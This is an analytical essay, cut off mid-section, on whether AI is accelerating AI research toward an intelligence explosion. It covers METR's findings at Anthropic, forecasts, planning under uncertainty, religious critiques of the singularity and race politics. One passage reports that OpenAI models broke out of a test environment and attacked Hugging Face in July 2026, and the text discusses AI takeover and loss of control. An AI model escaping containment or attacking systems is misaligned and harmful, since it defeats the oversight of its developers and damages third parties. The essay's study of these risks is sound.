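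Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other weaknesses that METR acknowledges. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. The estimate includes unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 without the newest of them.

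Outsiders also have to take a good deal on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the public still sees only part of the case for METR's conclusion. Anthropic has probably sped up, and METR's judgement deserves weight because its staff saw the redacted evidence. The evidence that the whole field has sped up since late 2025 is much weaker.

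### How much of the research AI does

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the company is now going twice as fast as before, it would be going about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

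But METR also thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when Anthropic's line became steeper. AI therefore explains the clearest bend in the data least well. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI.

Anthropic employees who use its best internal model estimate that AI makes them around twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these estimates, which come mostly from informal polls, very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a programmer who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments.

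Anthropic also reports that its "R&D Automation Index", the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index needs an outside check. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster.

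OpenAI claimed in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so OpenAI can make the claim even though its agents finish only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Success also varies greatly by type of work, with the agents completing 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. These figures are also OpenAI's own estimates.

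People still come up with most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. That is a real contribution, but the evidence for it is a few researchers' recollections of one project.

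Independent tests of AI agents on whole research projects are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, though they fit METR's finding that agents' judgement lags behind their coding.

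METR has also compared the cost of AI and human work, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 per cent improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human effort, a figure METR calls very uncertain. METR then let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same task. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while people would have gained about 4 per cent for the same money, though newer models may do better.

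A self-sustaining loop depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cunningham and colleagues' model breaks this feedback into separate effects. According to the METR note, the most uncertain of these is how much gains in model capability speed up algorithmic progress. The note reports no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's team at Anthropic also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident.

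Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes the opposite view. It accepts that models will become central to AI development, but predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring increasing waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. If so, the speed-up at Anthropic should fade as the company adds agents, but the published figures cover too short a period to show whether this is happening.

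### What forecasters expect

Forecasts based on recent trends give early dates. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Almost any curve fitted to an index that rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months will reach 100 very soon, but the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

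The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, on a scale like METR's, AI can by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it can complete tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of task that AI can reliably finish at work. But thezvi looks at the rate at which benchmark scores improve, and argues that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. The group has since updated its forecasts.

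The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and practised forecasters in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the forecasters' was 2047. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate much of AI research long before it met that standard in law or teaching.

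But the different definitions don't remove the disagreement. If automated research set off an intelligence explosion in 2028, AI would presumably master the other occupations soon afterwards. Someone who expects that to take until 2050 must doubt either that research will be automated so soon or that automating it will have such large effects. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some people who follow the subject closely have also been too cautious. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thezvi reports, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

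### Speed, acceleration and the loop

AI is improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers but is much less reliable at ordinary research work. Acceleration is probable at Anthropic and uncertain elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown a self-sustaining loop. Even if AI caused most of a twofold speed-up, that could be a one-time gain from a useful tool, and the pace might now hold steady. Better evidence of a loop would be a second, sharper acceleration at several companies, without a matching rise in staff or computing power, and with enough published data for outsiders to check the cause.

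## Does it make sense to plan for a singularity that may never come?

The measurements so far don't settle whether an intelligence explosion will come. Defenders of the singularity frame think people should plan for one even without being certain it will happen. They argue that the stakes are enormous and that any warning may be too short to complete some of the preparations.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. William MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement to find the ways of giving money and time that do the most good.

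### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask us to imagine that everything people invented, discovered and thought between 1925 and 2025 had come in the decade after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

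If everything sped up equally, history would be the same but shorter. But people can't think, hold elections or negotiate treaties ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think AI will probably cause something like this. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In 2025 they estimated that the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year models were becoming about ten times as efficient and the computing power for running them was growing 2.5-fold. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

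That scenario assumes that training runs can't get any bigger and that AI doesn't set off a self-improvement loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good or Chalmers did, and their forecast could come true even if the returns to AI research are too low for runaway self-improvement. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast recorded in October 2025, Thorstad criticized this kind of move, telling Haimes that people who now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis are backing away from what its proponents used to say. He is right that it's a different claim and needs its own evidence, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do offer some.

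The weakest part of their evidence concerns experiments, which extra thinking can't always replace or speed up. In a footnote, they try a model in which additional researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, even a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They need a tenfold speedup, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

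### What can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that the only problem that matters is alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. On that view, AI takes over if alignment fails and can solve everything else if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead list ten "grand challenges": AI takeover, new weapons, concentration of power, the locking-in of values, the treatment of AI agents and digital minds, claims on space, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, the sharing of abundance, and problems nobody has thought of yet. They calculate that one beetle-sized armed drone for every person alive would fit into a single large aircraft hangar. They also point out that a dictator with a robot army would no longer depend on human soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

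They agree that some of the work can wait. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But a small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and if the same group controlled a later superintelligence, nobody else could use it to undo the coup. Laws and treaties also take years to negotiate and can last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

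MacAskill and Moorhouse's best argument for acting early is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, so rivals have a reason to promise now that they will share. The winner would have no such reason afterwards, so waiting for better evidence would destroy the opportunity. But the promise is useful only if the winner has to keep it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very hard to arrange.

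### The same speed in quieter words

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts rapid but much less dramatic change. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that "we are past the event horizon" and that life so far is less weird than one might expect. He describes the use of AI to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He observes that people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will adapt and that the world will be rich enough to try new policies. His plan is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

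Sam Altman writes that progress looks vertical to anyone looking forward and flat to anyone looking back, though it is "one smooth curve". No point stands out on such a curve, or on Kurzweil's, so it is hard to say what would count as the singularity starting or failing to start. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said in an interview that we are now "in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote the same. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the analyst Brian Jackson disagreed. The models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

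Planning for a singularity is difficult if nobody can recognise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complains that Altman is trying to convince people everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman calls alignment a serious challenge, but he gives no reason to think anyone will solve it in time.

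Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses "the Singularity" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He rejects this idea because experiments and factories take time, but he also rejects the opposite idea, that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and what else limits progress. Particle physicists, for example, are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of intelligence. Biologists, by contrast, had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes, which more good minds might have seen sooner.

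Amodei's forecast is still radical. In a passage that e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* quotes, he predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which for those fields is nearly a century in a decade. He differs from MacAskill and Moorhouse much more in tone than in substance. He dislikes company leaders talking like prophets and thinks the science-fiction style puts most people off. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he adds that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash by calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that this stance narrows the range of measures people will consider and punishes those who speak plainly. Both may be right, since sober language probably wins more support but can hide how much the speaker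 expects to change.

### The break-even probability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure costs 1 unit and prevents 20 units of harm if an intelligence explosion comes. If p is the probability of an explosion, the expected gain is 20p − 1, so the measure is worthwhile when p is above 5 per cent.

Now suppose the measure also does 3 units of harm if no explosion comes. The expected gain is then 20p − 1 − 3(1 − p), or 23p − 4, which is positive only when p is above about 17 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent should adopt the harmless version and reject the harmful one.

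MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, which would justify planning for one. They also say that little would be lost if much of the preparation turned out to be unnecessary, and compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison is fair, except that insurers can set their prices from records of many fires, while there are no past intelligence explosions from which to estimate the risk.

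The decision also depends on how much people lose by waiting. Suppose that in a few years everyone will know whether an explosion is coming, but that a late start prevents only 10 units of harm. Waiting then has an expected gain of 9p, because people take the measure only if an explosion is coming. Acting now is better than waiting when p is above 9 per cent for the harmless measure and above 29 per cent for the harmful one. So even when acting now is better than doing nothing, waiting may be better still. If a late start would be useless, waiting gains nothing and the original thresholds of 5 and 17 per cent apply.

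### When the stakes swamp the odds

If the benefit is 20 trillion units instead of 20, the break-even probability falls to one in 20 trillion, and almost any precaution passes the test. Thorstad gives the example of a future that could contain 10^40 people. An action with a 10^-20 chance of bringing about that future is worth 10^20 lives in expectation, far more than any charity could save today. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls this way of reasoning fanaticism and has defended it.

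Thorstad hasn't decided whether to reject it, because the alternatives have strange results too. One alternative is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. But if 10 billion people already make the world half as good as possible, adding any number of happy people can't be worth more than the first 10 billion were.

MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that they aren't relying on a tiny chance. They don't need a vast future either, because their definition of a grand challenge also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A donor or a government cares about the chance that a particular measure will change the outcome, and that could be tiny even if an explosion is almost certain.

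The size of the stakes is also in doubt. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, removing it for this century adds only one century to humanity's expected future, because the same danger returns in the next. If the risk falls ten-thousandfold after this century, removing it now adds about 10,000 centuries. So a high risk is compatible with an enormous expected future only if the danger is brief. Thorstad says the most popular reason for expecting a brief danger is that superintelligent AI would guide humanity to safety, an argument he thinks depends on a singularity. If he is right, doubts about the singularity should lower estimates of the stakes as well as the odds.

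### What else the money could do

In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Harris suggests that doubt about the singularity should make people less worried about extinction from AI. This doubt might also weaken longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, since work on AI risk is one of its main examples. Thorstad says effective altruists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from charities that save a life for about $5,000 and towards AI safety. He would spend more of that money on poverty and preventable disease, where people already know what works.

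Haimes estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $180 million in 2024, which suggests that Thorstad's figure is too high. At $5,000 a life, this sum could have saved 36,000 people. To match that among the 8 billion people alive today, the AI spending would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about one in 220,000. That doesn't seem an impossible standard, even without counting future generations. But nobody can measure so small a change in the risk, while researchers can test whether mosquito nets prevent malaria.

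Thorstad also thinks that talk of extinction has taken over the term "AI safety", making it harder for researchers to get money and attention for problems such as military AI or the theft of data by foreign governments. This objection is weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who want people to worry about much more than extinction, including automated armies, the concentration of power and the manipulation of public debate. Work on these problems would be useful now. AI safety also isn't the main competitor for money, since Haimes puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $150 billion, more than 800 times what went to safety. Thorstad answers that donors who want to do the most good still have to decide where their next dollar should go.

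His advice depends partly on the singularity being unlikely, and he is wary of forecasts in either direction. He admits that sceptics have embarrassed themselves by saying AI would never do something it did six months later.

### Preparations that do damage

Training a few experts, building AI tools that check arguments, and agreeing on a trigger point would do little harm if no intelligence explosion came. But some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's other proposals could do more. They suggest that governments revise or waive rules that stop civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the most powerful AI models. This could expose confidential data. Compulsory tests before release could delay useful products. They also discuss letting the United States and its allies build a large lead, which could encourage a race between states.

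Their most surprising suggestion is to bring the explosion forward. If researchers improve AI algorithms faster now, there will be less room for improvement later, and progress at its peak might be slower and easier to manage. But this could also help cause an explosion that would otherwise not have happened. The break-even calculation works only if a measure leaves p unchanged, so it can't justify one that might raise p.

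If–then commitments are a better way to limit the damage. A company or government promises to introduce specified safeguards if tests reveal a specified dangerous ability. Until then it pays for little more than the tests. In the invented example, this would remove most of the 3 units of harm, because the costly safeguards would take effect only when the danger looked real. But it can be hard to recognise the danger when it arrives, as the doubt over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold shows. The company or government also has to keep its promise even when that means falling behind a competitor.

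## Is the singularity an apocalyptic belief, and does that count against it?

Anyone who plans for an intelligence explosion needs a rough estimate of how likely it is, and some critics think believers got their estimate from religion. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, repeats an old joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". (Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will take the faithful up to heaven.) The critics mean that the singularity is an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of history or of the world, with machines in the place of God.

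### The comparison

Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in *Apocalyptic AI*: people felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books about robots and AI. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that the religious believers and the AI writers both think the change is near and certain. His main examples are two books by Kurzweil and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

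The table shows his comparison alongside the views of people who fear extinction. Their column follows *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as described in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025).

| | Ancient Jewish and Christian texts | Kurzweil and Moravec | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die | Companies are racing towards machines they can't control |
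| The break | God will soon defeat evil | Machines will soon surpass human intelligence | Machines may soon escape human control |
| Is it certain? | Yes, God has decreed it | Yes, evolution leads there | No, governments could still stop it |
| The world afterwards | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual paradise, then a thinking universe | Probably one without people |
| What people become | Immortals in angelic bodies | Immortal software | Extinct |

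The comparison fits Kurzweil well, and he might not object to it, since he calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion. He and Moravec also expect a resurrection, in which future machines would simulate the dead so exactly that, in their view, the copy would be as good as the original.

But Geraci chose the books that fit best. Kevin Warwick, another writer he discusses, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. I. J. Good doesn't mention eternal life in his argument, although he does promise a kind of rescue when he claims that human survival depends on building the machine. Someone can accept Chalmers's three premises and still feel at home in a human body.

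The comparison mostly fails for people who fear that AI will cause extinction. They don't expect a better world or better bodies, and extinction would kill good and bad people alike. They also want to prevent it, which nobody in the Book of Revelation tries to do with the end of the world. MIRI, for example, proposes an international "off switch" for AI development. These people are more like Jonah, who warns Nineveh that it has forty days left. The city repents and God spares it, so the destruction Jonah predicted doesn't happen because people heeded his warning.

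Critics often mention one more feature, an elect who understand what is coming. Geraci doesn't list it, but it fits fearful believers as well as hopeful ones. O'Sullivan calls Sam Altman a "reluctant prophet", burdened with dangerous knowledge. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found to prepare future leaders, had more than 1,200 applicants for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Belief in such a group is weak evidence of religion, though, because experts on epidemics also think they see a danger before other people do.

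Geraci's best evidence that culture shapes these hopes comes from Japan. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought offerings of flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, meaning the potential for buddhahood, though he denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Robots had a place in religious life there without being expected to end history. Western engineers therefore probably got some of their expectations from their culture rather than from the machines. This doesn't show whose expectations are right, and Geraci leaves that question open.

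### An older dispute about progress

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern philosophies of history are Christian eschatology in secular form. Christians expected history to end in salvation. Hegel and his successors kept the idea that history is heading towards a final purpose, but replaced God with reason or progress. On this view the singularity is only a late example, in which Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns replaces providence as the explanation for why history moves towards its end.

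Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, rejected this view in the 1960s. Hui (2023) explains in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* that Blumenberg thought treating modern ideas as borrowed theology undermines the legitimacy of the modern age and overlooks what is new in it. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, Blumenberg distinguished eschatology, in which something from outside history breaks in and ends it, from the idea of progress, in which a process already under way inside history continues.

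The singularity has something of both. The feedback loop that might produce an intelligence explosion runs on ordinary chips, programs and researchers, all inside history, so the explosion is a theory of progress by Blumenberg's distinction. Vinge's opaque wall, beyond which every existing model of the world fails, looks much more like an intrusion from outside. Löwith's thesis therefore fits the singularity as a horizon better than as an explosion, because we can ask whether software that does research will speed up research without having a view about where history is heading.

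Hui takes from Löwith the idea that people still imagine time in a biblical way, as running towards an end, and he thinks this prevents them from understanding their future. He takes from Blumenberg the warning that an old category can hide a new thing, and he believes this has happened to AI. He calls the singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as near. But he also writes that associating it with theology does nothing to help us understand AI, which is a good reason for critics to do more than call it apocalyptic.

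Hui thinks AI is new in the way it uses feedback. A mechanical watch works by a simple chain of causes and stops if one gear fails, whereas a learning machine can use its errors to change how it works. Hui thinks most people still picture machines as clockwork imitations of human beings, and so can only imagine them improving until they replace us. Optimists look forward to this and pessimists dread it, but both ask which jobs are safe or whether a program can match Bach, when they could ask what people might become able to do with such machines. Meanwhile, technology companies keep announcing the end of various professions and then try to bring it about.

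Hui is right that people spend a lot of time on these questions, but he doesn't show that an apocalyptic sense of time is the reason. A translator who has never heard of the Last Judgment can still worry about being replaced. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect a break, but this hardly limited their imagination, since it led them to consider ten kinds of problem, from drone armies to claims on space. Hui also points out that people once feared trains, cars and aeroplanes and then got used to them. The comparison gives him little support, because trains never helped to design better trains, as AI might, and Hui himself insists that machines with feedback are new.

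### Who gains from the story

Other critics are more concerned with whom the belief serves than with its origins. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues that the promise of immortality disguises corporations' claim to govern social life without democratic control. He also complains that the futurists never say who will get to live for ever.

Researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since about the middle of the last century. O'Sullivan thinks such a date is convenient for companies, because it is close enough to justify enormous investment now and too far away for anyone to have to answer for it yet. He also points to OpenAI, whose board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that companies talk about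 saving humanity until it conflicts with making money. The episode shows that OpenAI's board couldn't restrain its chief executive, but not that nobody believed in the mission, since the employees may have thought Altman was the best person to carry it out.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticize a whole intellectual milieu, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL* from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The first five are roughly movements to enhance human beings, bring about a good singularity, spread into space and reason better. In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the drive to build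 artificial general intelligence come from Anglo-American eugenics.

Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative. We can infer little from it about what people want to do, because it covers both those who want superintelligence as soon as possible and those who want to stop anyone from building it. The link with eugenics, if Gebru and Torres are right about it, is a good reason to look closely at how these movements rank people by intelligence, but it has no bearing on whether AI can automate AI research.

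Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps by what they have written. They use the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", which is roughly a shared vision of the future that science and technology could bring about. They chose one text for each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy. They asked four things of each text:

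- What future does it describe?
- Who gains and who loses?
- Is AI a break with earlier technology or a continuation of it?
- How much can people do to change the outcome?

MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments act together. Andreessen thinks more technology can solve any material problem, and sees regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and considers it legitimate to refuse to build a harmful system. Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless find determinism in all three, because each camp presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

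This is too broad a definition of determinism. By the same standard, a doctor is a determinist if she tells a patient that an infection will kill him unless he takes antibiotics. Three texts also can't show how many people hold these views, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers. They do have better evidence that governments treat AI as inevitable. They cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. China's inclusion is some evidence against the view that this sense of inevitability comes only from Judaism and Christianity, though the idea could have spread to China from elsewhere.

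The critique from interests fits some people much better than others. Altman warns about superintelligence and also sells the systems he says are leading to it, whereas MIRI wants to shut that business down. Andreessen invests in technology for a living and dismisses the warnings. If a financial interest discredits a belief, it discredits his confidence that AI is safe as much as it discredits Altman's warning.

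### What the origin of a belief can prove

Judging a claim false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like the Creation in Genesis. The resemblance turned out not to matter, because in the 1960s astronomers found the faint radiation that physicists had predicted from the theory.

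The origin of a belief does matter when someone is relying on another person's judgement. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, and then hears that an expert predicts one. If such experts predict an explosion 80 per cent of the time when one is coming and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, Anna should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. She then learns that this expert longs to live for ever and would have predicted an explosion whether or not one was coming. She should go back to 20 per cent, but no lower, because his prediction is no longer evidence either way. If he gave her an argument she can check herself, his motives don't affect it.

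The same goes for financial interests. Anthropic's stake in fast progress is a reason to check its estimates, but it doesn't make progress slow.

The record of failed predictions gives critics a better argument. Davis compares futurists to Harold Camping, an American evangelist who announced that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and, when it didn't, moved the date to October. Davis says futurists have similarly been pushing back the predicted arrival of human-level machines since the 1940s. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, adds that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses, and that champions of godlike machines don't really address how big a leap it is from today's useful tools. Good's date has also passed, and Vinge's last date is 2030. This record is a fair reason to start with low odds of a singularity.

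Camping's prophecy that the world would end in 2011 was testable, and it failed, so testability alone doesn't separate forecasts from prophecies. But nothing anyone could have measured in 2010 would have made the prophecy more or less likely to come true. An intelligence explosion should have early signs, such as further acceleration without a matching rise in staff or computing power. If no such signs appear, people who expect an explosion should become less confident. If they only move the date, Davis's comparison with Camping is fair.

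Sceptics also have to revise their views. In 2021 Davis wrote that AI systems couldn't perform without human operation or intervention, but OpenAI itself estimates that its agents now finish many research tasks unaided.

These tests apply only to part of what Kurzweil predicts. Nobody can point to similar signs that people will upload their minds, that machines will bring back the dead, or that the universe will wake up. None of this follows from an intelligence explosion, which could produce superb automated scientists without ending death, so each prediction needs its own evidence. The religious pattern plausibly explains why anyone combined them. Geraci's comparison is most useful here, because it helps readers find conclusions that go further than the argument.

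A serious criticism of the singularity frame is that it gives people an excuse to neglect present problems. Geraci reports that advocates of apocalyptic AI expect the future to solve many of our main ethical and practical dilemmas. O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about talk of extinction. The frame can also distort decisions about public money, because almost any research budget looks reasonable when the expected outcome is so large. In 2007 a report by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity and concluded that it was difficult to overestimate what nanotechnology would mean for society.

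Talk of inevitability does harm too, even if an intelligence explosion is likely, because it makes decisions by companies and governments look like facts of nature. O'Sullivan wants workers to have a say over the algorithms that manage them, and citizens' assemblies to decide whether their city uses facial recognition. He would also require developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and favours international limits on the most dangerous research. He says none of this depends on whether superintelligence arrives. But safety tests and international limits would matter even more if it did, and many of the people he accuses of distracting the public also call for them.

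## What politics follows from expecting a singularity?

A government that expects an intelligence explosion still has to decide whether to hurry it, share it or try to prevent it. People who want to hurry it usually also claim that whoever is slightly ahead when it starts will soon be too far ahead for anyone to resist. Bostrom called a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage". If a few months' lead can turn into one, governments have reason to fear coming second about as much as losing a war.

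### How a short lead could become decisive

In the earlier model of software progress, r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 30 days. If a rival starts the same process 60 days after the leader, the leader's software is about five times as good as the rival's at that point, and 38 times as good another 60 days later. If both had doubled their software every 30 days, the gap would have stayed at a factor of four. Even fast progress therefore has to accelerate to make a short lead decisive.

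Even then the lead may not last. The rival might steal the software, and the gap would also close if both sides reached the limit of what their chips can run. The leader would have to turn its better software into power before losing the lead.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either the United States or China could pull so far ahead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that months could be enough once AI does all the research. That may be true of software, but a missile defence also has to be built and tested, and a rival's nuclear submarines would still be at sea in the meantime.

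Lindsay (2025), who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, is much more sceptical in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He argues that machines can observe and act in battle, but people still have to judge what a war is for and what it is worth. He also puts the chance of AI exceeding human abilities in every area by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. That estimate is hard to justify after the progress of the past two years, but his point about war doesn't depend on it. A country could have the best AI scientists and still misjudge how long its enemy would fight.

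### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a race in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. He expected the American government to end up running the project to build it. He compared a lead of a year or two to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also thought a comfortable lead would make the world safer, because the leader could stop for a few months to solve safety problems without being overtaken.

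This is the best argument for racing, but it requires the leader to give up some of its lead just when the lead seems most valuable. It also assumes the rival won't speed up in response.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a gentler version. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries, and build powerful AI quickly. It would use its advantage to defend itself and to attract other countries by sharing the benefits of AI with those that supported it. Eventually even its rivals might decide to accept those benefits rather than keep competing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote his later remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to make better AI.

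The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. His main reason is that people are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them, so the winner of the race might be the first to lose control. If he is right, it matters little which country is ahead.

### Why two cautious powers might both race

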